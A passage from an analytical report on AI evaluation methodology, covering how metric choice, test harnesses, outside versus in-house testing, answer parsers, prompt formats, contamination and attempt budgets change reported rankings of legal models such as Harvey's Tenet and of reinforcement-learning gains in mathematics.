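In the study, the proprietary Qwen-3.6-Plus led on micro-F1 with 79.97%, against 79.53% for the open-weight Qwen-3.5. Qwen-3.5 led on macro-F1 with 60.08%, against 59.09% for the proprietary GPT-6.1-sol. Neither lead means much, because the micro-F1 lead amounts to about six citations and the 95% intervals for the two macro-F1 scores overlap almost entirely.

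More than half of Qwen-3.5's lead on macro-F1 comes from the rarest category, "Other". Qwen-3.5 scored 6% there and GPT-6.1-sol scored zero, which adds 0.6 points to an average over ten categories. The category has 18 citations, so Qwen-3.5 probably labelled only one or two of them correctly. Macro-F1 penalizes poor performance on rare categories, but it also lets a few lucky answers change the score a lot. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting both measures.

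### Choosing a metric when the winners differ

The best reason to choose a metric is that it matches how people will use the output. A security team will run the query it receives, so running the query is a better test than reading pasted rows. F1 may still be the wrong summary if the team has more alerts than it can check, because precision should then get more weight. Researchers combining studies of children of a certain age need the age range, while extra detail does little harm, so medium matching would suit them better than lenient matching.

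In citation checking, the open-weight Qwen-3.6-35B is better at detecting that a citation is wrong, while GPT-6.1-sol is better at identifying the kind of error, so the better choice depends on the use. An editor screening a manuscript, for example, may only want to know which citations are wrong. When Liu and colleagues reduced the models' ten-label predictions to two labels, correct and incorrect, Qwen-3.6-35B scored 96.7% on macro-F1, compared with 93.2% for GPT-6.1-sol. With all ten labels, GPT-6.1-sol had led by 59.1% to 49.4%. The 95% intervals don't overlap in either case, so this reversal is unlikely to be luck.

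Agreement with experts is another test of a metric. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares how closely different grading methods follow human graders, and finds that answer matching by language models gives accuracy figures similar to those from humans. In Tan and colleagues' study, the judge gave the same verdict as human annotators in 85% of the cases on which the annotators agreed. But this kind of check shows only that a judge applies a rule properly, not that the rule is good. Security researchers reviewed a sample of the judge's grades for CTI-REALM and found them sound, but their review could not have revealed the faults in C1, C2 and C3, which the benchmark scored without a judge. It would be better to have experts rank complete outputs by usefulness and see which metric comes closest to their ranking.

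Developers should also choose the metric before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever one favours their model. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (Lu, Zhu and Li, 2026) compared two methods of extracting facts from documents by how much each one's score dropped when a fact was spread over several sentences. Under the original answer key, the first method's drop was 0.031 larger than the second's. Under a corrected key, with the same predictions, it was 0.005 smaller, which is effectively a tie.

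They recommend fixing the scoring rule in advance, rescoring under the reasonable alternatives, and declaring a tie if the alternatives disagree. In tests on translation systems, this cautious policy caught all 14 reversals, but most of the ties it declared were false.

Under the policy, the CTI-REALM medians show a tie on C1 and C3 and a lead for proprietary models on C4, where the old and new scores agree. Garg and colleagues calculated their new measures from stored runs, so they could have seen how each choice affected the ranking. But there is little sign that they chose the measures to support their main claim, that open-weight models match the best proprietary ones, because the new measures mostly helped the proprietary models.

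## Harvey Tenet: how the ranking changes with who runs the test

In August 2026, Harvey presented Tenet, a legal model it had trained from Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3. Harvey reported that Tenet completed almost twice as many held-out LAB tasks as Kimi K3, ranking second on that benchmark and first on a related one. Tenet is probably a better legal agent than Kimi K3, but some of the published comparisons exaggerate its lead, because Harvey ran Tenet in one set-up and took other models' scores from companies that had used a different one.

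### How Harvey trained Tenet

Harvey and the training company Fireworks AI trained Tenet on about 1,750 tasks built like those in LAB, with an average of 50 criteria each. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* counts 1,749 public tasks in LAB, including a later extension on in-house contracts. The numbers are so close that Harvey may have trained on the public benchmark itself, though neither Harvey nor Fireworks says so. The test tasks come from a private set, but training on the public ones would have made Tenet very familiar with the test's format and how answers are scored.

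During reinforcement learning, Tenet attempted each task eight times, and a judge model, Kimi 2.6, graded the attempts. The reward combined the share of criteria met with the number of underlying legal issues solved, and added a bonus if the work met every criterion. On a rubric with 50 criteria, meeting the last one raises the share by 2 percentage points, the same as meeting any other. If the bonus were worth 0.2, the share and bonus together would give a perfect attempt 1.2, compared with 0.98 for an attempt that missed one criterion. The bonus therefore pushes the model towards completing whole tasks, which LAB's all-pass rate counts.

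The training method scored each attempt relative to the other seven at the same task. When all eight earned nearly the same reward, small errors by the judge could determine which looked best, so Harvey had those groups graded again. Harvey also gave a small reward for brevity. The work took two months on about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips, even though Harvey trained only a small set of added parameters.

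Rewarding brevity seems to have kept costs down. According to Fireworks AI, Tenet costs $5.92 per LAB task and Kimi K3 costs $5.62.

### The gain on LAB

Fireworks AI reports all-pass rates on LAB of 19.7% for Tenet and 10.8% for Kimi K3. The private test set has 120 tasks, so Tenet completed about 24 and Kimi K3 about 13. With so few tasks, Tenet's score has a standard error of 3.6 points. If the standard error of the lead is about the same, the true gain could be anywhere from 2 to 16 points. Tenet's lead is probably real, but "almost twice as many" completed tasks is a loose estimate.

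The two models also ran in slightly different harnesses. Tenet used LAB's standard harness plus a finish tool, which lets an agent declare its work done. Harvey had added the tool for training and kept it for the test. The scores for Kimi K3 and the other rivals came from Vals AI's leaderboard. Vals AI added a finish tool in version 1.1 of its test, where Kimi K3 scores 12.9%, so its 10.8% score presumably comes from the earlier version without the tool.

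In the same update, Harvey repaired the private tasks, and Vals stopped ending a run when the model's context window filled up or when the model paused without finishing. Vals also fixed how the file tools read folder names, so documents saved to certain folders now reach the judges. Kimi K3's rise of 2.1 points therefore can't be attributed to the finish tool alone, and it is small enough to be chance. Against Kimi K3's new score of 12.9%, Tenet's lead would be 6.8 points instead of 8.9, unless the repairs would have raised Tenet's score too.

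Harvey ran every model itself on LAB: Contracts, the extension for in-house contracts. Tenet scored 11.3% and Kimi K3 9.3%, which Harvey describes as completing 20% more tasks. The test set has 50 tasks, so the difference is one task. Tenet's first place is therefore weak evidence that it is better at contracts than Kimi K3 or any other model with a similar score.

### Who ran the other tests

Harvey reported results on seven more benchmarks. The table shows who ran Tenet on each, and where the rivals' scores came from.

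| | Who ran Tenet | Source of rivals' scores | Kimi K3 to Tenet |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX Agents, corporate law | Harvey, in its own harness | Mercor, in Mercor's harness | 58.8% to 74.0% |
| Redline Bench | Harvey, in the standard harness | Crosby, the benchmark's maker | 49.3% to 55.5% |
| APEX, legal tasks | Mercor, blind | Mercor | no significant fall |
| PRBench, hard questions | Harvey, with the standard settings | Scale AI, out of date | 36.0% to 36.8% |
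| LegalBench | Harvey, with a fixed answer format | Vals AI | no significant fall |
| CUAD and MAUD | Harvey | Harvey | no significant fall |

Tenet gains the most on APEX Agents, but the comparison there is also the least even. The benchmark tests long professional tasks in a simulated workplace, and Harvey used the part written by practising corporate lawyers. In Mercor's harness, a model reaches files and applications through a fixed set of tools. Harvey instead let Tenet type commands directly into a system that held all the files. Kimi K3 without the extra training rose from 58.8% to 67.5% when Harvey ran it the same way. So 8.7 points of Tenet's 15.2-point lead over Kimi K3's published score came from the harness, and 6.5 came from training. Fireworks AI presents all 15.2 points as a gain that carried over from training.

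Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 7.7 points higher in Harvey's harness than in Mercor's, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.2 points lower. Because the effect was mixed, Harvey showed Mercor's published scores for the rival models. This favored GPT-5.6 Sol, but it made Tenet look 7.7 points better against Claude Fable 5 than it would have if both had been run in Harvey's harness. Harvey deserves credit for publishing the figures that make this correction possible, but they don't show how Tenet would do in Mercor's harness. Training can help less in an unfamiliar harness, as happened with the software-repair model SWE-Lego.

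Redline Bench gives a cleaner comparison because Harvey used Crosby's standard harness, scripts and judging. An agent negotiates a contract over several rounds by making tracked changes, and a judge compares its edits with rubrics written by attorneys. Tenet gained 6.2 points, close to the 6.5 that remained on APEX Agents after removing the effect of the harness. Training on LAB-like tasks therefore seems to have improved Tenet's work on other legal tasks, though by less than the headline gain on APEX Agents suggests.

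LegalBench raises a different problem, the format of the answer. Its questions date from a time when models only continued a text, and its grader accepts only an exact match. If a question asks what kind of trademark a name is and the right answer is "fanciful", a modern model that writes "the mark is fanciful" gets no credit. Harvey therefore used a setting that forced Tenet's answers into a fixed structure. This seems sensible because it adds no legal knowledge. But the rivals' scores came from Vals, and if Vals did not use a similar setting, any lead for Tenet on LegalBench could partly reflect better formatting. The test on Bangladeshi law described earlier shows how large such an effect can be.

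Harvey ran all the models the same way on CUAD and MAUD, two tests of reading contracts and merger agreements. It could not use the benchmarks' usual score because that requires the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers, which most closed models don't provide. On CUAD, it used an F1 score that counts a passage as found if its Jaccard similarity to the lawyers' passage is at least 0.5. Jaccard similarity is the number of words the two passages share divided by the number that appear in either. If the lawyers marked 40 words and a model returned those 40 plus 20 more, the similarity would be about 40/60, or 0.67, and the passage would count. With 50 extra words, the similarity would be about 0.44, which is too low to count.

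The best safeguard against a favourable set-up was the blind test on APEX, an older benchmark than APEX Agents. Mercor ran Tenet on 100 private legal tasks without showing Harvey the tasks, the runs or the scores for each task, so Harvey could not adjust anything to suit them. Tenet performed at the same level as Kimi K3. Mercor is not a disinterested tester, since it supplied training data for Tenet and developed APEX Agents with Harvey.

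Harvey trained Tenet for long tasks with files and tools, while APEX measures legal reasoning, so the lack of a gain on APEX is not a failure. The same applies to the hard questions in PRBench, a test of professional reasoning in law and finance. Tenet gained 0.8 points there on 250 questions, which Harvey calls statistically insignificant. Training made Tenet better at carrying out legal work, but there is little sign that it learned more law.

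### One benchmark, several leaderboards

Harvey took its rivals' LAB scores from Vals because Vals's way of testing was closer to its own than other companies' were. The choice matters a great deal. *Kimi K3 for Legal Work* (2026), from the model's developer, Moonshot AI, reports that Kimi K3 completed 26.7% of tasks in Artificial Analysis's version of LAB, more than any other model there. In Vals's version it completed 12.9%. Artificial Analysis and Vals each used 120 private tasks from Harvey, possibly the same ones. If the two scores were independent, the 13.8-point gap would have a standard error of about 5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

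The two testers' scores for the untrained Kimi K3 differ by more than the 9 points Harvey reports gaining from training it. The untrained model's 26.7% in Artificial Analysis's version is also higher than Tenet's 19.7% in Harvey's. Tenet might score well above 26.7% in Artificial Analysis's version, so this comparison doesn't show that training made Kimi K3 worse.

The leaderboard in Mercor's *Harvey LAB* gives a third set of scores. It has these five models in the same order, but much closer together:

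| | Artificial Analysis, version 1 | Mercor |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 26.7% | 14.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.2% | 14.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 13.3% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.5% | 9.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.0% | 8.6% |

Kimi K3 leads Claude Fable 5 by 12.5 points in one column and by half a point in the other. From the first column alone, a reader would conclude that an open-weight model is far ahead of the best Claude model, and from the second, that the two are tied. Mercor also tested Claude Opus 5, which came first with 17.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 13.2% on yet another set of tasks, in the comparison with Harvey's fine-tuned GLM-5.1.

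Claude models do much worse on Vals's leaderboard. In the October 30 results, the best Claude model, Sonnet 5.5, is joint 19th of 33 models with 10.4%, and Opus 5.5 is 21st with 9.2%. Several much cheaper open-weight models rank above both. These two Claude models are newer than the ones near the top of the other two lists, and one of Vals's two judges is a Claude model.

Artificial Analysis has documented how its first version differs from Harvey's original, and Vals has done the same for version 1.1 of its own:

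| | Vals AI, version 1.1 | Artificial Analysis, version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Harvey's, with some additions | its own |
| Tools | six tools for files and commands, plus scripts for Word, Excel and PowerPoint | a simple tool for running code |
| Names of output files | near misses accepted, as in Harvey's version | exact match required |
| When the context window fills up | earlier material is condensed | earlier material is condensed |
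| Judges | GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Artificial Analysis also wrote shorter prompts for the agent and the judge, and left out Harvey's document scripts so that the test would measure a model's unaided ability. Requiring exact file names can only lower a score, but Kimi K3 scored twice as high under that rule, so other differences must have outweighed it. To find out which ones, a tester would have to change them one at a time and run Kimi K3 and at least one Claude model in every set-up.

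Artificial Analysis has since changed its rules. In *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1*, three judges from different companies grade each task, and the task's score is the share of judges that find every criterion met. A memo that two of the three pass earns two-thirds of a point, but a material hallucination (a serious invented claim) reduces the task's score to zero. Astra for Law 6.2, apparently a legal version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, leads with 20.8%, and the general GPT-6.2 Astra is second and third at different effort settings. On Vals's October list, OpenAI's best model is the older GPT-6 Astra, in 24th place with 7.1%.

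Tenet does not appear on that list. Its second place on LAB comes from comparing Harvey's measurement of its own model with Vals's measurements of the other models, and that will remain the case until an outside tester runs Tenet and Kimi K3 in the same harness.

### When the harness adds more than training

A student project at Stanford University in spring 2026 compared the two on LAB. The students left the parameters of Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, unchanged and built a legal harness around it. The harness first identifies the kind of document the task calls for. It then has the model tie each finding to a source and write structured notes before drafting, and puts the draft through rounds of checking and repair. The students found this design through about 200 rounds of automated search.

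They then tried to train the model to work as well without the special harness as it did with it. These are the criterion pass rates on 188 held-out tasks:

| | Plain harness | Legal harness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 40.3% | 69.1% |
| Trained on records from the legal harness | 39.9% | 62.7% |
| Trained to match the harness-guided model on that model's text | 37.2% | not reported |
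| Trained to match the harness-guided model on its own text | 45.9% | not reported |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 67.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.5, untrained | 85.5% | 75.6% |

The legal harness added almost 29 points without any training. Three methods trained the model to imitate harness-guided work. In the plain harness, the best of them recovered less than 6 of those points, and the other two left the model slightly worse than before. One likely reason is that a model trained on good records never practises recovering from its own mistakes. The best method used the model's own text, which fits this explanation.

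Reinforcement learning recovered 27 of the 29 points. It rewarded the model directly for meeting LAB's criteria, as Tenet's training did, rather than teaching it the harness's procedure. The same judge, GPT-5.4-mini, graded both the training and the test, so some of the gain may come from the model learning what that judge tends to reward. No version of the small model completed a single test task, so neither the harness nor the training raised its official LAB score. The students' reward also included a bonus for perfect work, but a model that almost never earns the bonus can learn little from it.

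GPT-5.5 lost about 10 points in the legal harness. The procedure that helped a small model organise its work apparently hindered a stronger one. Similarly, Harvey's harness helped Claude Fable 5 on APEX Agents but hurt GPT-5.6 Sol. If a developer designs a harness around its own model and runs every rival in it, the rivals may be at a disadvantage even though every model is treated equally.

Training can also add more than the harness. Harvey's LAB Diligence benchmark asks for a memo on the risks in a collection of company documents that can run to 80 million tokens, far more than any model can read at once. No ordinary set-up met more than 43.8% of the criteria. Harvey and Baseten built a harness in which a lead agent searches the documents by writing code and hands parts of the work to other agents. With an untrained GLM-5.2 as the lead agent, this harness met 46.1% of the criteria. Harvey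 then trained GLM-5.2 on records of its own most thorough work, and the score rose to 60.1%. The untrained model had delegated too little of the reading, and training taught it to delegate more.

In that case the 14-point gain came from training, since the harness stayed the same. In other Harvey results, the effect of training is harder to separate from the effect of the test setup. With Applied Compute, Harvey trained GLM-5.2 inside the software that runs its Review Table product, which pulls facts from up to 10,000 documents into a table. The trained model beat the strongest rivals by 3.6 points on answers and 12.1 on citations, at about a tenth of the cost per cell. Harvey attributes the gains to training inside the product, where the model could learn the product's search results, format and citation rules. That makes the model better for Harvey's customers, but the rivals were tested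 on those rules without having trained on them.

Harvey's work on searching a law firm's past files gave its model an even larger head start. Before the test, Qwen3.8-27B processed about 100 million tokens of fictional client files and stored what it learned in notes and in its parameters. Rivals such as Claude Opus 4.8 had to search the same files afresh for each question. Harvey scored the models by criteria points per 100,000 tokens used to answer, which leaves out the tokens used in preparation, and its model led by 190.8 to 129.3. This measure is reasonable for a firm that will ask thousands of questions about the same files, because the preparation is spread over all of them, but not for a firm that will ask only a handful.

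### How long a lead lasts

By October 30, four models on Vals's leaderboard scored above Tenet's 19.7%, with Gemini 4 Argon first and Muse Spark Open second. Differences between test versions may explain some of this, though Kimi K3 gained only 2 points from one version to the next.

In November 2026, Harvey followed Tenet with models trained from four American open-weight models, including Muse Spark Open, Beam 1.0 and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Before any legal training, these three scored 25.0%, 4.6% and 3.8% on Vals's leaderboard. The 21.2-point gap between the highest and lowest scores is more than twice the gain Harvey reported for Tenet, so the choice of base model can matter more than the training. A high final score is therefore evidence of good training only when compared with the base model's score in the same harness.

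Harvey had held a similar lead before. In August 2024, Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) reported that the company's proprietary models produced 74% of a lawyer-quality answer on its own benchmark, more than any public model. Answers earned points for what a lawyer would need and lost points for faults such as invented facts. General models of that period scored about 60%, according to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026).

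That lead lasted less than nine months. In May 2025, Harvey (2025) reported that seven models beat the system it had originally tested. Harvey had optimised all seven for use inside its own product, so the result did not show that off-the-shelf models could beat that system. By February 2026, however, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 scored about 90% on the benchmark without Harvey's system, compared with the 74% that had once put Harvey in the lead.

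*Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS*, an analysis by the research firm Sacra, goes further and claims that these results forced Harvey to scrap its fine-tuned model. Harvey's own account does not mention scrapping anything. It describes adding models from Anthropic and Google, and argues that no single model was still the best at every legal task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was strong at drafting but weak at preparing for trial because it struggled with hearsay rules.

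Gabe Pereyra, Harvey's co-founder and president, discussed those years in a talk published by Sequoia Capital as *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*. He said general models had improved so fast that each new one soon included the gains a company had made by training the last. He argues that training is now worthwhile because open-weight models are strong enough to reach the frontier on a specific kind of work. He also warns that a model can do very well on Harvey's benchmarks and then perform badly in a general assistant. For example, a model that excels at reviewing an acquisition may be worse at drafting an email. Harvey cannot train on its customers' files, and its artificial tasks do not match what customers ask for.

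The Kimi series so far gives Pereyra's argument some support. Moonshot's next general model after Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 11.7% on Vals's leaderboard, slightly below K3, so it did not reproduce Tenet's gain. Other developers made the models that beat Tenet's score, and Harvey could train at least one of them, Muse Spark Open, with the same tasks and rubrics.

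## Mathematical reasoning: gains measured against an underrated starting point

In 2025, several research groups reported that reinforcement learning had raised the mathematics scores of small open-weight models by 20 to 40 percentage points. In two of the best-known papers, about half of the gain disappears when the untrained model is tested under standard settings. These papers compare a trained model with its own base model, which anyone can download and retest, so an unfairly low starting score is easy to detect. The models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, but no comparison with a proprietary model has been checked as thoroughly.

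### Checking the baselines

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Without rerunning any models, they compared the score each paper reported for the untrained model with that model's score in its developer's official release or in a standardised evaluation. Most of the papers reported a much lower baseline, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the properly tested original.

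The standardised scores come from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). Prabhu is an author of both that paper and the critique, so the critics were partly relying on their own measurements. However, the developers of two other trained models, SimpleRL-Zoo and Absolute Zero, also found starting scores of about 64% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model at the centre of the dispute.

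Three of the seven papers show how much the baseline matters. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, including one given at random. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) trained models on a single problem, repeated many times. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen et al., 2025) rewarded models for being confident in their answers, whether or not the answers were right. The scores below are for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The last column subtracts the standard baseline from the trained score.

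| | Baseline as reported | Baseline under standard settings | Trained score | Reported gain | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao, reward for correct answers | 49.4% | 64.3% | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Shao, random reward | 49.4% | 64.3% | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Shao, reward for answer format | 49.4% | 64.3% | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |
| Wang, one example, 1.5B model | 36.0% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 37.6 | 21.9 |
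| Wang, one example, 7B model | 51.0% | 64.3% | 79.2% | 28.2 | 14.9 |
| Prabhudesai, 7B instruction-tuned model | 83.4% | 82.9% | 88.2% | 4.8 | 5.3 |

The last row comes from a revised version of the paper, and its baseline matches the standard one. The model in that row was also trained on the test problems, though without the answers. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test with separate training problems, it gained only 1.1 points.

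The remaining gains are rough estimates, because each compares a trained score from one setup with a baseline from another. If the standard settings would also have raised the trained score, the true gain is larger than the table shows. Checking this requires running both models in the same setup, which Chandak and colleagues could not do for papers that had not released their trained models.

### Why the starting scores were low

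Mathematics tests usually require a model to put its final answer in a box, marked by a typesetting command, and the parser reads the answer from there. Wang and colleagues found that the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model used the box in only 60% of its MATH-500 responses. They then trained it on about 1,200 problems with a reward for any answer the parser could read, right or wrong. Its score rose from 36.0% to 65.0%, compared with 73.6% when the reward required the right answer. Most of the gain therefore required no information about which answers were correct.

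The parser rarely missed correct answers in the untrained model's responses. When Wang and colleagues had a judge model look for the correct answer anywhere in those responses, the score was 35.8%, almost the same as the parser's. About 40% of the responses ended in repetition, so the model had often failed to reach a final answer. The format reward probably taught it to finish its responses.

Parsers do miss many correct answers on multiple-choice tests. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, generated answers from models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, then scored the same text with different parsers. These are the gains for one pair of models on 500 school science questions:

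| Where the parser looks | Gain from training |
|---|---|
| Only in the box | 30.6 points |
| In the box or in a clear statement such as "the answer is B" | 9.8 points |
| In the box first, then for any letter in the text | 1.0 point |
| Only on a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 points |

The untrained model tended to state its choice in a sentence, while the trained one put it in the box. Across four pairs of seven-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests, the average gain was 22.5 points with parsers from public code, but 4.0 with Lyu's own parser, which reads both kinds of answer. Language models that independently read a sample of the responses also attributed most of the gain to format.

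On ordinary mathematics problems, both models nearly always put their answers in the box, so the choice of parser made almost no difference. The choice also mattered little for a 32-billion-parameter pair, where format accounted for only 2% of the gain on multiple-choice tests. The size of the error depends on whether the two models write their answers in different places, which a tester can easily check by scoring stored responses with each parser.

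**Prompt format.** When Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python," its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The model couldn't run code, but it did better when it wrote its reasoning as a program. The same sentence lowered the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%, so using one prompt for every model can make a comparison unfair.

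Sampling temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1 for nine models, and scores changed by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures tended to give better but less stable scores. They recommend finding the best setting for each model separately, since a shared setting may suit one model and hurt another. The limit on response length also matters, because a model that reaches it before giving its answer gets no credit.

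**Number of examples.** A prompt can include worked examples, which show the model what a finished answer looks like. Wang and colleagues took the single problem they had used for training and put it in the prompt instead, with a solution written by the model:

| | No example | One example in the prompt | Trained on that example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model | 36.0% | 59.0% | 72.8% |
| 7B model | 51.0% | 75.4% | 79.2% |

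For the larger model, putting the example in the prompt raised the score by 24 points, compared with 28 from training. The choice of example mattered, since four official examples from Qwen's developers raised the same model only to 59.2%. Chandak and colleagues admit that comparing a trained model without examples to an untrained one with examples isn't entirely fair, but they argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt, which are easy to add. That seems right for a claim about new abilities, though a company might still prefer the trained model because its prompts are shorter.

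### How the criticised researchers responded

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the follow-up to *Spurious Rewards*, reported that the original paper's results held across several prompts. It also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was even more sensitive to prompts than the critics had suggested. Meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points to about 69%, two points below its score after training with random rewards.

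The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at the ICML conference in 2026 still reports gains of 21.4 points from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. The low baseline makes the first figure a poor measure of what training added. Shao and colleagues argued that training brings out habits the model already has, not that random rewards teach it mathematics. They also warned other researchers not to draw conclusions from Qwen models alone, and the size of the model's improvement with placeholder text supports that warning.

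Prabhudesai and colleagues write in their revised paper that the Qwen mathematics models start at "zero or near zero", but their table shows 74.4% and 83.4% on MATH-500. The sentence is probably left over from an earlier version with much lower baselines. The revision also compares their method with a reward for format alone, which accounts for 3.9 of the 4.8 points gained by the larger mathematics model but only 1.2 of the 6.1 gained by the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

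Wang and colleagues say in their appendix that much of their improvement came from correcting the format. With one training example, the model rewarded for correct answers scored 7.4 points higher on MATH-500 than the model rewarded for format, and 5.8 points higher on average across six tests. These differences are smaller than the total improvement, but they are better estimates of what the correct answer contributed.

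### What survived a common setup

Many of the papers also report results on AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong school students. Each year's test set has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. At a score of 30%, the standard error from the choice of problems alone is about 8 points.

Scores also change when the same test is run again. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed, the number that starts the random sampling. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024. Moving a model to a different computing cluster changed its AIME score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds. Many of the reported improvements in 1.5-billion-parameter models were smaller than this variation. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on such small tests.

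They then tested trained models and their starting points in one setup, with ten runs on AIME and three on MATH-500:

| | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base model) | 64.3% | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9% | 22.7% | 10.7% |
| LIMR | 76.5% | 30.7% | 7.8% |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4% | 28.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 82.9% | 15.7% | 10.7% |
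| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (base model) | 84.9% | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS3 | 84.2% | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| DeepScaleR | 87.8% | 37.0% | 30.3% |

Measured against a fair baseline, reinforcement learning still added 12 to 15 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500. That is about what remained of Shao's and Wang's gains for the same model after a rough subtraction to correct the baseline, which suggests that the subtraction was roughly right. But the Qwen developers' own instruction-tuned version scored even higher on that test.

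The second starting point, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, had already been trained on a stronger model's reasoning, and most further training added little. Open-RS3's developers had reported 46.7% on AIME 2024 (14 of 30 problems). Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 29.7% for the same model, one percentage point above the starting model. DeepScaleR was the exception, improving on both years' exams.

LIMR gained 10 points on AIME 2024 and lost one on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the training suited the older test in particular. Each year's test has only 30 problems, so a single model's result could be luck, but Oat-Zero shows the same pattern. Another possible explanation is that the models had already seen the older problems.

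### Problems the models had already seen

In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026, first released in July 2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5 had seen popular test problems in its original training. They showed a model the first part of a problem and let it continue. A model that has never seen the problem can rarely guess the exact numbers and wording that follow. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of MATH-500 from the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

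Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, ran a similar test, giving models only the first 80% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right final answer to 58% of the shortened MATH-500 problems but to none from AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. Qwen models had no consistent advantage over Llama at completing general-knowledge questions, so they are not simply better at guessing the rest of a text. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), the Qwen developers acknowledge in their technical report that contamination is possible because the training and test problems in the MATH collection are so similar.

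A base model and its further-trained version have seen the same contaminated problems, so contamination does not necessarily inflate the gain between them. It does if the further training makes the model better at recalling what it has seen. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, but they may appear to work because they strengthen behaviours that help the model retrieve memorised solutions.

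To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any length. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved performance beyond the base model's, while random and incorrect rewards did not. Shao and colleagues saw a similar pattern on AIME. On the 2024 exam, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 exam, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

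These results are good evidence that MATH-500 exaggerates what poor rewards can do for Qwen. They don't prove that memorization is the whole explanation, because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways. *Checking the Checkers* describes two rival accounts. In one, a detail of the training algorithm strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, such as writing code. In the other, strong models can improve even with noisy rewards, as some models outside the Qwen family do. The studies used different prompts, models and training settings, so the question remains open.

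### Unequal numbers of attempts

Tu and colleagues argue that researchers often give the trained model more attempts than the base model. A paper might report the trained model's pass@k over many attempts but give the base model only one or a few. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it at least once in eight attempts 94% of the time. The apparent gain from training would then come mostly from the extra attempts.

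Equal budgets can also shrink a real gain. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, DeepScaleR beat its starting model on AIME 2024 by 9.0 points with one attempt, but by only 0.2 with ten. Its training had made correct answers more likely without greatly extending the range of problems it could solve. By contrast, S1.1-7B, which learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, led its starting model by 5.7 points with one attempt and 13.5 with ten. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), three trained models beat their base model at small numbers of attempts, but with 32 attempts on AIME 2026 the base model scored 36.7%, level with one of them and ahead of the other two. Those leads amount to two or three problems, so chance could explain them.

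Tu and colleagues also compared 14 published scores of trained models with their own standardised results. The published score was higher in eight cases and lower in six. The largest difference was for Open-RS3, which had a published score of 46.7% but scored 30.9% in their test, close to Hochlehnert and colleagues' figure. This mix of higher and lower scores suggests that much of the disagreement comes from differing methods and chance, rather than from researchers consistently favouring their own models. Some papers had averaged 32 or 64 attempts, which makes a score steadier but doesn't raise it on average.

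A model's willingness to guess can also distort a comparison. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave no usable answer to 2,492, while a version trained by reinforcement learning left 63 unanswered. On the questions both answered, their accuracy was almost the same (17.4% and 17.1%). If a test counts a blank as wrong, the second model gains points by guessing, though a user might prefer the first.

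Tu and colleagues propose that every claimed gain be reported with equal numbers of attempts, a curve of accuracy against the number of attempts, at least three seeds, the rate of unanswered questions and a contamination check. Most of this requires more testing but no new training.

### From base models to proprietary rivals

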